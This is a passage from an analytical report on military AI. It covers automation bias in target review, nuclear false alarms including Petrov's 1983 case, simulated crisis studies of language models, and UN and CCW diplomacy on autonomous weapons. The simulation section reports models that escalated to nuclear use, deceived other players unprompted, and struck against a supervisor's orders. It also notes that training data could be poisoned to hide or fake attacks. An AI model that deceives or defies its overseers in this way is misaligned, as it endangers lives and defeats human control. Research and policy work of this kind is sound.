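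Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice attributed to a human or an AI and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If this pattern holds in armies, a short introductory course could make officers more likely to over-rely on AI until they receive further training.

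The participants were members of the public answering a survey, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Officers have more training and answer for their decisions, which could make them more careful. But they also face fatigue, time pressure and superiors who want results, so the survey is weak evidence of how large the bias would be in a headquarters.

Medical studies come closer in one respect, because they test trained professionals on their own work. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right, and even the most experienced got only about 45%.

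A 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, involved 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. Two groups could consult a language model's advice on six written cases, but one group's advice contained deliberate errors in three of them. That group scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with about 85% for the group given correct advice. Part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than deferring to bad advice, since no group worked without AI. The trial still suggests that a course does not fully protect people from deferring to bad advice.

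Radiologists and doctors differ from targeting officers in ways that could affect how many errors they catch. A patient does not try to deceive the scanner, as an enemy might, and a doctor can usually order another test. The medical results make it unsafe to assume that an officer will catch most errors, but they do not measure the share that officers in any army actually catch.

### A thousand proposed targets

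A calculation with invented numbers shows why the rate matters. Software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 900 are lawful and 100 are mistakes. Officers review every target and, to keep things simple, never reject a lawful one. Officers at one headquarters spend 20 seconds on each target and catch 30% of the mistakes. Officers at another spend ten minutes on each, consult a second source and catch 80%.

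| | Quick review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|
| Total review time | About 5.6 hours | About 167 hours |
| Mistakes caught | 30 | 80 |
| Targets approved | 970 | 920 |
| Mistaken targets among those approved | 70 | 20 |

Both headquarters could truthfully report that they comply with a clause requiring "human approval of every strike", because an officer authorised every target. But the first would approve 50 more mistaken strikes than the second.

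An investigator could not detect the difference from approval rates either. If the software were right 97% of the time, perfect reviewers would approve 97% of the list, the same suspiciously high share that the quick reviewers approve. To interpret the figure, the investigator would need to know how many proposals were wrong, which the review was supposed to find out.

A longer list of targets can also cancel the benefit of careful review. If the second headquarters asked the same software for 4,000 targets, the list would contain 400 mistakes. Even at its higher catch rate, the headquarters would approve 80 of them, more than the careless headquarters approved from its shorter list. A standard for review therefore needs some limit on the number of targets per reviewer, or the software can produce more targets than the reviewers can properly check.

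The extra time is valuable only if the officer can use it to check other information. An officer who spends ten minutes looking at the image that misled the software may end up making the same mistake. A recent drone picture, a phone call to someone who knows the village, or a list of protected buildings could reveal an error that the original image would not.

### Attacks that leave no time for review

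Some attacks allow only seconds to respond, far less than the 167 hours the careful headquarters took. Ireland proposed that humans should keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate objected that in air defence, a person would probably be unable to intervene meaningfully before the incoming missile arrives. A ship's crew could die if a rule required human approval for each interception.

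Norway replied that the proposal did not require constant direct control. If the law calls for a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. For missile defence, most of the judgement can come before the attack, when the crew sets what the ship's guns will treat as a threat. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* describes systems such as the Phalanx ship gun as firing at objects rather than people and repeating programmed actions within tight limits. The US directive similarly exempts from its senior review some supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases.

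Setting limits in advance works only if the limits are good. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The crew had little time to decide and fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that one cause was the battery's criteria for identifying such missiles, which were too broad for the threat from Iraq. Narrower criteria set beforehand might have protected the airmen better than having a human crew decide under pressure.

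The objection that human checks take too long is strong for missile defence but much weaker for attacks that an army plans itself. A building on a target list will usually still be there after a ten-minute check. Mobile launchers are an intermediate case, because their crews may drive off while an officer checks. An army could accept that some launchers will escape, or use a quicker procedure only where few civilians live. Either choice would make the army less effective, and states that expect to fight a faster enemy will resist both.

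States could limit automated responses to cyber attacks by type of action. Software might be allowed to disconnect a country's own network within a second, while any action that damages computers abroad would need a person's approval. That would keep the defence fast without letting the software choose whom to attack.

### Evidence that control was real

The most direct way for a government to show that its officers were in control would be a test in which the army secretly adds known mistakes to the lists they review, with safeguards to remove them before any strike. A record of approvals would not be enough. If officers reject 40 of 50 planted mistakes, the army has good grounds to think that the review works, but if they reject only 15, it knows that its review is like that of the quick headquarters in the example. Officers might learn to recognise planted cases, so the army would have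 to keep changing them. The test would also miss kinds of error that its designers had not thought of.

Training records would help if they showed that officers had practised with faulty software. An officer who has had to work out why the system labelled a farm lorry as a launcher knows more about its weaknesses than one who has only passed a course on how to operate it. Given what Horowitz and Kahn found, the army should test officers' judgement after training instead of assuming that it has improved.

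Time and information are easier to measure. Logs could record how long each file stayed open, whether the officer looked at anything besides the software's recommendation, and how many other files were waiting. Long review times prove little, since an officer can leave a file open without reading it, but a median of 20 seconds for strikes on houses would be hard to explain. Whether a rival could ever inspect such logs is a separate problem of verification.

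*State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict*, from a Harvard Law School programme, asks whether the legally responsible person can still exercise enough "cognitive agency" when relying on AI. The paper is about humanitarian work, but the question also applies to targeting. One check would be to ask the officer, before the strike, to explain why the target is lawful without citing the software's score. An officer who can point only to a score of, say, 87% has not made the judgement that the law requires.

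Authority to refuse is the hardest to document. An officer may have the formal right to reject any target but also a daily quota, a commander who questions every rejection, and colleagues who approve twice as many targets. Investigators could check whether superiors overruled refusals and whether the officers who refused most often kept their posts. They could also check whether reviewers who fall behind can halt new proposals, because otherwise the software sets the pace of the attack even though a person approves every strike.

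## Crisis escalation and the decision to use nuclear weapons

Careful review of targets limits the harm from software errors during a war. In a crisis between nuclear-armed states, similar errors could start a war or turn a conventional war into a nuclear one. AI could make either outcome more likely by leaving leaders less time to decide, producing a false warning of attack, or recommending force when waiting would be safer.

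### Time, warnings and advice

A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States. If the US military needed eight minutes to confirm a launch, five to brief the president and five to carry out an order (these figures are invented), the president would have about twelve minutes to decide. Software that confirmed launches in two minutes would give the president six more minutes.

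But a government's rival would have faster software too. If a government believes its rival can use AI to find and destroy its missiles within minutes, it may plan to fire before it is sure an attack has begun, or allow commanders to fire without asking for permission. AI would then shorten the time for a decision even if every computer worked correctly, because each side would be reacting to what it expected the other to do.

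False warnings could come from poor training data or from sabotage. In *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, point out that engineers have little data for training AI for nuclear command systems. No country has fired a salvo of nuclear missiles at another, so the software has to learn from tests and simulations. It may do well in exercises but fail in unfamiliar conditions. An adversary could also tamper with the training data so that the software ignores certain threats. A third country or a terrorist group might tamper with the data to make the software show an attack that isn't happening. Either kind of tampering could go unnoticed until a crisis.

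The effect of bad advice is harder to see. A planning tool might offer four military options and leave out the option of waiting. A leader could then reject the top recommendation and still choose from a list skewed towards force. Advisers would probably notice the missing option if they had an hour to decide, but they might not if they had six minutes.

### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow showed a missile launch in the United States, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, though he wasn't certain. Relations between the superpowers were very bad at the time. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

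Petrov later gave several reasons for his judgement. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar showed nothing, although it could not have seen missiles that had only just taken off. The satellite system turned out to have classified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches.

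Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation whatever he told them, so nobody can say how close the world came to nuclear war. The case still shows what a human check consisted of. Petrov's best argument, that nobody would begin a nuclear war with five missiles, came from his idea of how a war would start, not from the satellite data. A modern image classifier might be better at recognising sunlight on clouds, if engineers had given it enough examples, but it would not take that argument into account. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could include it in its analysis, but only if someone had designed the system to do so.

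He distrusted the system partly because it was new. An officer who had worked for ten years with software that had never raised a false alarm would be more prone to automation bias.

### Why most alarms would be false

A warning system can be extremely accurate and still be wrong almost every time it raises the alarm, because real attacks are so rare. Assume the following:

- The sensors pick up 10,000 harmless events a year that could look like an attack, such as space launches, missile tests and reflections.
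- One real attack happens in 100 years. This figure is only for the arithmetic and is not a forecast.
- The system detects 99.9% of real attacks.
- It wrongly raises the alarm for 1 harmless event in 10,000.

Over the century, a million harmless events produce 100 false alarms, and the one real attack has a 99.9% chance of triggering an alarm. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore 0.999 ÷ (0.999 + 100), or about 1%. The table shows how this changes under other assumptions.

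| Situation | False alarms in 100 years | Real attacks detected | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system described above | 100 | About 1 | About 1% |
| A system with a tenth of the false alarms | 10 | About 1 | About 9% |
| The first system, plus a second AI that uses the same satellite data and repeats half of its errors | 50 | About 1 | About 2% |
| The first system, plus a separate radar that confirms 99% of real attacks and 1% of false alarms | 1 | About 1 | About 50% |
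| The first system, if real attacks were 100 times as frequent | 100 | About 100 | About 50% |

Separate radar is a far better check on satellite warnings than a second AI because sunlight on clouds does not affect radar. Soviet engineers dealt with the 1983 fault similarly, by checking the satellites' reports against those from another satellite in a different orbit.

Officers could also find it harder to doubt a warning system that makes fewer errors. If a system gave 100 false alarms a century, they would see about one a year and learn to be sceptical. If it gave only ten, many officers would see their first alarm after years without an error. Assuming one real attack a century, that alarm would still be false about ten times out of eleven.

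The last row describes something like a severe crisis, when leaders have good reason to take an alarm more seriously. But their belief that the crisis is severe may come from software. If an AI forecast wrongly convinces a cabinet that the rival is preparing to attack, ministers may treat an alarm with a 1% chance of being real as if the chance were 50%. The mistaken forecast and a separate false alarm could then together lead to a launch, even if neither error was dramatic.

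### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested what language models might advise in a crisis by asking them to play national leaders. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. They repeated the game ten times for each model and starting scenario, and scored the countries' actions by how far they escalated. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises the study as finding that all five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, but that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. Violent or nuclear actions were rare, though they occurred with most of the models.

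Max Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared language models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. This study has the most useful design of the early ones because it includes people's responses to the same problem. But developers have long since replaced the models tested in both studies.

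In 2025, Rongwu Xu and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations with twelve newer models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5. Fujimoto and Benz report that models took catastrophic actions and deceived others without instructions to do so, and that some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not eliminate these behaviors.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another. They played 21 games, 329 turns in total, as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident, and the opponent could not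 tell that the choice had been replaced.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from minor ones to surrender. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

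GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A safety test without time pressure could miss how a model behaves in a crisis. However, Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

A much larger test found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. It varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

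GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the difference cannot come only from the choice of models. Part of it arises because Payne counted a game as nuclear if a model crossed the threshold on any turn, and games averaged about 16 turns. The rest probably comes from the design of the games. Payne's models faced an opponent that kept escalating, and every game ended with a winner, so they had little reason to compromise.

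The models' answers also varied when nothing important had changed. Jensen and colleagues found that models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of escalation questions, and that the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers on 24% of questions. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, also chose nuclear use most often.

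The language of the question can also affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent gave nine models the same decision in a game between two fictional countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons, varying only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models had refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, but all nine answered when the decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

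As that refusal suggests, a model playing a character in a game may behave differently from one advising a real government. A military product would also have its own instructions, data and safeguards. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players face the same scenarios, so their results cannot show that the models were more warlike than people. Multiple-choice questions also left out options such as asking for more information or consulting allies. Most importantly, none of these studies tested whether a leader who receives a model's advice decides differently from one who doesn't.

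The instability of the models' recommendations is harder to explain away than their aggression, because the evidence for it comes from comparing each model with itself. Advice that changes from a nuclear threat to talks when the facts are the same is a poor basis for either decision.

### How better information could calm a crisis

AI could also prevent escalation. Software that compared each flash a satellite detected with the position of the sun might have dismissed the 1983 alarm before it reached Petrov. Other systems could show that a rival's troops were returning to barracks, or find a harmless explanation for a power cut at a missile base. If the analysis took two minutes instead of eight, leaders would have six more minutes to check it or call the other side.

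This argument is strongest for software designed to find reasons to doubt a warning. If such software wrongly cast doubt on a real attack, a country whose submarines could still retaliate would lose less than if it started a war over a false alarm, such as one caused by reflected sunlight. A country with a few vulnerable missiles might not accept the risk of dismissing a real attack.

Better information about a rival's weapons could also escalate a crisis instead of calming it. Mobile missile launchers discourage a first strike because an attacker cannot be sure of destroying them all. If AI made the launchers easy to find, the attacker might be tempted to strike early, and the defender might fire first for fear of losing them. Governments that claim AI can calm crises should therefore specify which uses they mean.

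### What nuclear-armed states have promised

In 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" means the promise covers at least some of the work that precedes a launch order, as well as the order itself.

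On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first such joint statement by the two countries. It covers only the decision and does not mention warnings, forecasts or options.

Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having promised human control in some form. These promises are all political, and a government might gain by breaking one. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2025) in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems could be more credible because people had less control over them. A leader trying to frighten a rival might therefore want to appear to have handed the decision to a machine.

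### Resolution 80/23

Mexico proposed a broader commitment at the UN in October 2025, initially co-sponsored by Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. It became General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The preamble warns that AI could distort decisions, shorten the time available to make them and produce misleading outputs, which could lead to accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It also quotes the 2024 statement and the 2022 wording, but attributes the 2022 wording only to France and the United Kingdom.

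The resolution has four operative paragraphs:

1. The Assembly demands that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice and rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. They should also inform relevant forums voluntarily, as far as national security allows.
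3. It stresses the need for shared understandings and confidence-building measures in existing disarmament forums.
4. It puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, in 2026.

The first paragraph is the most ambitious because it covers the whole command system. But the resolution does not define control or oversight, and its use of "demands" creates no legal duty. The second paragraph leaves room for dispute over who must act, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states.

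The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. So did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

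RSIS summarises their reasons. Russia thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text did not reflect AI's possible benefits for nuclear command systems, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan thought the resolution omitted other risks involving both AI and nuclear weapons, and overlooked differences in how states manage their systems and what they disclose.

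The complaint about benefits has some merit, since the preamble mentions AI's potential to help verify disarmament but not to improve warning. Switzerland voted for the resolution but thought it could have included more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Egypt regretted that the text had become much less ambitious during negotiations and that the nuclear-weapon states had rejected it anyway.

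An incomplete preamble seems a weak reason to oppose a principle that France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already endorsed. RSIS suggests that nuclear-armed states did not want even a non-binding text to create expectations about their conduct. That explanation is plausible, given the demand for oversight of whole command systems and the request to publish policies.

In the First Committee's 2026 debate, India said that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with*. India also said that AI in nuclear command raised "real questions". News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) dates the statement to 19 October. Like the US–China wording, India's principle covers who makes the decision but leaves open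 what informs it.

### A leader who sees only what AI produced

Suppose a president is woken at three in the morning. Software has combined satellite and radar data and reports 40 incoming missiles with 94% confidence. A second model forecasts that the rival intends to destroy the president's nuclear forces. A third has drafted three options, all nuclear strikes. An officer reads the results aloud, and the president, who has six minutes to decide, chooses the smallest strike.

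| Commitment | If a machine launched by itself | If the president decides in this way |
|---|---|---|
| China and the United States, 2024 | Breaks the commitment | Complies, because a human made the decision |
| France, the United Kingdom and the United States, 2022 | Breaks the commitment | Depends on whether people controlled the steps "critical to informing" the decision |
| Resolution 80/23 | Contradicts paragraphs 1 and 2 | Probably contradicts paragraph 1 if nobody could check the software |

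Under the 2022 wording, a government could argue that the officer who read out the results was "involved", but it would be harder to argue that the officer had control. The promise requires both, so this arrangement should not meet it. However, without an agreed definition, a government does not have to accept that reading.

Control over what informs the decision would need more specific rules. At least one warning channel should share neither data nor software with the AI, because the radar in the earlier calculation was so valuable for its independence. As in targeting, an officer should be able to justify the conclusion without citing the software's 94% figure. Staff who have not seen the software's list of options should draft their own, including waiting and contacting the rival. If a language model contributes advice, staff should ask it the same question several times and tell the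 president if its answers differ.

A government has reasons to adopt these rules even if its rival does not, because it would suffer from acting on its own false alarm. That makes them easier to justify than limits on weapons, which can weaken a state that adopts them alone. The main drawback is that the rules take time to follow. A state that fears losing its missiles within minutes may decide not to wait for a second opinion. In that case, an agreement that made the missiles less vulnerable could do more to preserve human control than another promise about AI.

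## Binding treaty or voluntary principles

The nuclear-armed states have made all their commitments on AI in political statements. Autonomous weapons are the only military use of AI for which governments have spent years drafting a text that could become law. In November 2026 they again postponed deciding whether to make it law. For other military uses of AI, they have relied on voluntary principles, which lost support in 2026.

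### From discussion to draft

In 2013 the parties to the Conventional Weapons Convention told their chair to hold an informal meeting on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met three times from 2014 to 2016, and the parties then set up the expert group. In 2019 they included their agreement on humanitarian law and human responsibility in eleven guiding principles.

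An attempt to go further failed in December 2021. SIPRI reports that objections, particularly from India and Cuba, forced the group's Belgian chair to turn its draft report into a summary in his own name. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, blamed the United Kingdom, the United States, India and Russia for using the consensus rule to block progress. Both accounts may be right, because a text that needs consensus can fail when some states find it too strong and others find it too weak. Cuba has since sponsored a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons alongside Austria and Mexico, so it probably did not share Russia's reasons for objecting.

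At the parties' annual meeting in November 2023, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure. More than a day was lost, and observers could not attend most of the real work, as Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* describes. The meeting still gave the expert group a three-year mandate. The successive mandates show how slowly the task has changed:

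| Year | What the parties asked diplomats to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | "Discuss the questions" related to the technology |
| 2021 | "Consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "Consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The verb "elaborate" in the latest mandate is not much of a new commitment, because the 2021 wording, which UNODA reproduces, already contained it. The main change is in what the group has to produce, which went from possible measures to the parts of an instrument and then to the instrument itself. None of the mandates required the result to be binding.

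Support for opening negotiations grew quickly once a draft existed. In September 2025, Brazil read out a statement on behalf of 42 countries calling the chair's text a "sufficient basis for negotiations", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In one week in March 2026, the number of states holding this position rose from over 40 to over 70. WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks, attributes part of the rise to a group of African states.

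### What the draft elements contain

The CCW Group of Governmental Experts stipulated that no part of its December 2025 draft had reached consensus until the whole text had. The drafts described autonomous weapons, set out measures for human control, and covered four other subjects.

- **Prohibitions.** States would not use autonomous weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, that cause unnecessary suffering, or that nobody could use in line with humanitarian law.
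- **Restrictions.** States could use other autonomous weapons within limits on targets, time and area.
- **Duties over a system's life.** States would review a weapon's legality, test it in realistic conditions and train the people who use it.
- **Accountability.** States and individuals would remain responsible for what the weapon does, and armies would need a chain of command that makes this possible.

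The draft prohibitions would ban very little that is now lawful. Humanitarian law already outlaws a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, whether a computer or a person aims it. The draft would be more useful if it named designs that fail this test, so that a state could not claim its weapon passes merely because its own engineers say so. Stop Killer Robots complains that the drafts omit autonomous weapons that target people, the largest category it wants to ban.

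The duties that apply throughout a system's life would do more, because software changes after an army has bought it. Suppose the munition in the fuel depot case passes its legal review, and engineers later retrain it on records of past strikes, some of which wrongly list farm lorries as launchers. The weapon looks the same, but the review no longer describes it. Reviewers would catch this if they had a duty to repeat the review after any significant change, and if somebody had defined "significant".

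Accountability is the hardest of the four to put into effect. If the retrained munition destroys a lorry and kills the farmer, the state is responsible under international law and may owe compensation. But criminal liability usually requires that an individual intended the unlawful result or was reckless about it. The commander relied on the test results, the engineers relied on the strike records, and the analyst who wrote "launcher destroyed" made an honest mistake. An investigator could not determine which of them to charge from a sentence confirming that humans remain responsible. States would need to assign that responsibility in advance, for example by requiring a named officer to approve each software update.

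### The November 2026 Review Conference

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In August the ICRC (2026) had urged states to use it to launch negotiations on a new protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. About a dozen states eventually supported that deadline. A proposal to finish a binding protocol by 2028 had much wider support.

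Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the organisers cancelled some of the formal meetings. Delegates did much of the bargaining behind closed doors. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account of how the proposal changed. By Thursday evening the main parts were in square brackets, the usual sign that delegates have not agreed on the words. On Friday a new draft offered a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed able to explain. The later versions were:

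1. a protocol, which would be binding
2. "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol"
3. "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements"
4. at about two in the morning, a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions"
5. by half past three, a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions

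The treaty's supporters made their largest concession between the third and fourth versions, when they stopped asking for any binding content. Russia reportedly still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the final version dropped both.

Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and the meetings he reported on were not open. Other accounts support his main points. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* quotes diplomats who described hours of argument over a few words. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The claim that Russia's delegation had no instructions from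 Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind is a rumor, though it would fit what happened.

Under the new mandate, the expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 on an instrument about applying humanitarian law to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it is to recommend a legal form, which could be a binding protocol. A News reports that the disputes over procedure also kept the parties from using the review conference for its purpose, which is to review how well states carry out the convention and its existing protocols.

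Thöni and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, both called the result a significant achievement, and Nakamitsu said the path to a binding instrument was still open. But Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, said states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year", according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

Dropping the word "negotiate" probably matters less than the campaigners fear, since delegates will argue over the same sentences either way. Deciding the legal form last could do more damage. A government that does not know whether "must" will become law has to bargain as though it will, so the result may be a voluntary text as weak as a treaty would have to be for Russia to accept it.

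### Where governments stand

Reuters reports that Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding rules at the conference. In 2023, the United States was willing to set out what existing law requires for autonomous weapons, but not to create new law. It submitted draft articles on that basis with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but without Russia or Israel.

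China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. A 2022 Chinese paper defined unacceptable weapons so narrowly that few armies would want to build one. One of its criteria was that nobody could switch the weapon off. China can therefore favour a treaty in principle and lose very little if states adopt its definition.

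European governments disagree. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the seven sponsors of the one-year proposal. A CCW (2025) working paper in support of negotiations lists 44 states, including France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden, but not the United Kingdom, Poland, Ukraine or the Baltic states. The joint statement behind it called for negotiations on "an instrument", so its signatories can still disagree about whether that means a treaty.

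Votes in the General Assembly's First Committee, where every UN member can vote on disarmament questions, show more support:

| Committee vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | States against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

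Hürriyet Daily News (2026) names the five opponents in the October 2026 vote. The committee votes before the full Assembly decides, and the Assembly's totals usually differ a little. Support stayed nearly level while the main request became stronger, moving from a report by the Secretary-General in 2023 to negotiations in 2026.

Voting for a resolution still commits a state to little. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, well below the 163 that voted for the resolution. Its count at the midpoint of the Review Conference was 98, partly because not every UN member belongs to the convention.

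Supporters could start negotiations without Russia's consent. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority of parties agree, the UN must convene a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) reports that a majority is 65 parties and that 66 had already declared themselves ready to negotiate on the expert group's text.

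That is one state more than the required majority, and it may not hold, because states that are ready to negotiate may not be ready to override Russia and the United States. Under Article 8, such a conference also adopts protocols in the same manner as the convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. A majority could therefore open the conference but still need everyone's agreement to adopt a protocol.

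### Whether existing law is enough

The United States, Russia and Israel argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, as Dias (2026), in *ONU prepara regras para controlar desenvolvimento de 'robôs assassinos' até 2028*, reports. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Humanitarian law applies to every weapon, including those that nobody had invented when states wrote it.
2. Its rules are clear enough to separate lawful uses of autonomous weapons from unlawful ones.
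3. Armies have procedures that make them follow those rules.
4. New rules would bring costs and no benefit.

Nobody in the talks disputes the first premise. Critics object that the law regulates conduct in armed conflict but not the sale of person-hunting drones to criminal gangs. The UN human rights office warned before the conference that such weapons could become easier for gangs and armed groups to obtain. Governments could address this gap through export controls, so it is not by itself a reason for a treaty on how armies fight.

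The second premise is the weakest. According to Reaching Critical Will, the United States has told the expert group that existing law does not require human control. The ICRC thinks the law already requires users to be able to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects. Two careful legal teams could therefore read the same rules and give a commander opposite advice. Suppose the depot commander sends a munition to search a valley for two days. This could be lawful on the American view if the commander expects little civilian harm, but it is probably unlawful on the ICRC's view because nobody can know who will be in the valley tomorrow.

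Armies seldom reveal how a weapon selected its target, so courts often lack the evidence they need to settle hard cases, and a military manual binds only the army that wrote it. These limits weaken one possible argument for relying on existing law, which is that every legal rule has hard cases and that manuals and courts settle them over time.

Supporters cite legal reviews as evidence for the third premise. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful, and the United States, which never joined the protocol, carries out reviews under its own policy. Critics object that each government reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, so rivals cannot tell whether a review was rigorous. They add that only a minority of states are known to conduct reviews regularly.

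Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what rule the treaty sets. A ban on all autonomous weapons would take away ship defences that save lives. A duty to repeat legal reviews after software changes would take money and time but would hardly make a weapon less accurate. The argument also contains a tension, because states would lose no freedom of action by signing a treaty that only repeated their existing duties. Opponents can answer that a treaty might turn a disputed reading of the law into a fixed one. That is a fair worry, but it only arises if the law is disputed, which contradicts the second premise.

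So the argument fails, but that does not prove that states need a treaty. They could clarify the law in a non-binding document, as a group of states did for private military companies in the Montreux Document of 2008.

### The voluntary track

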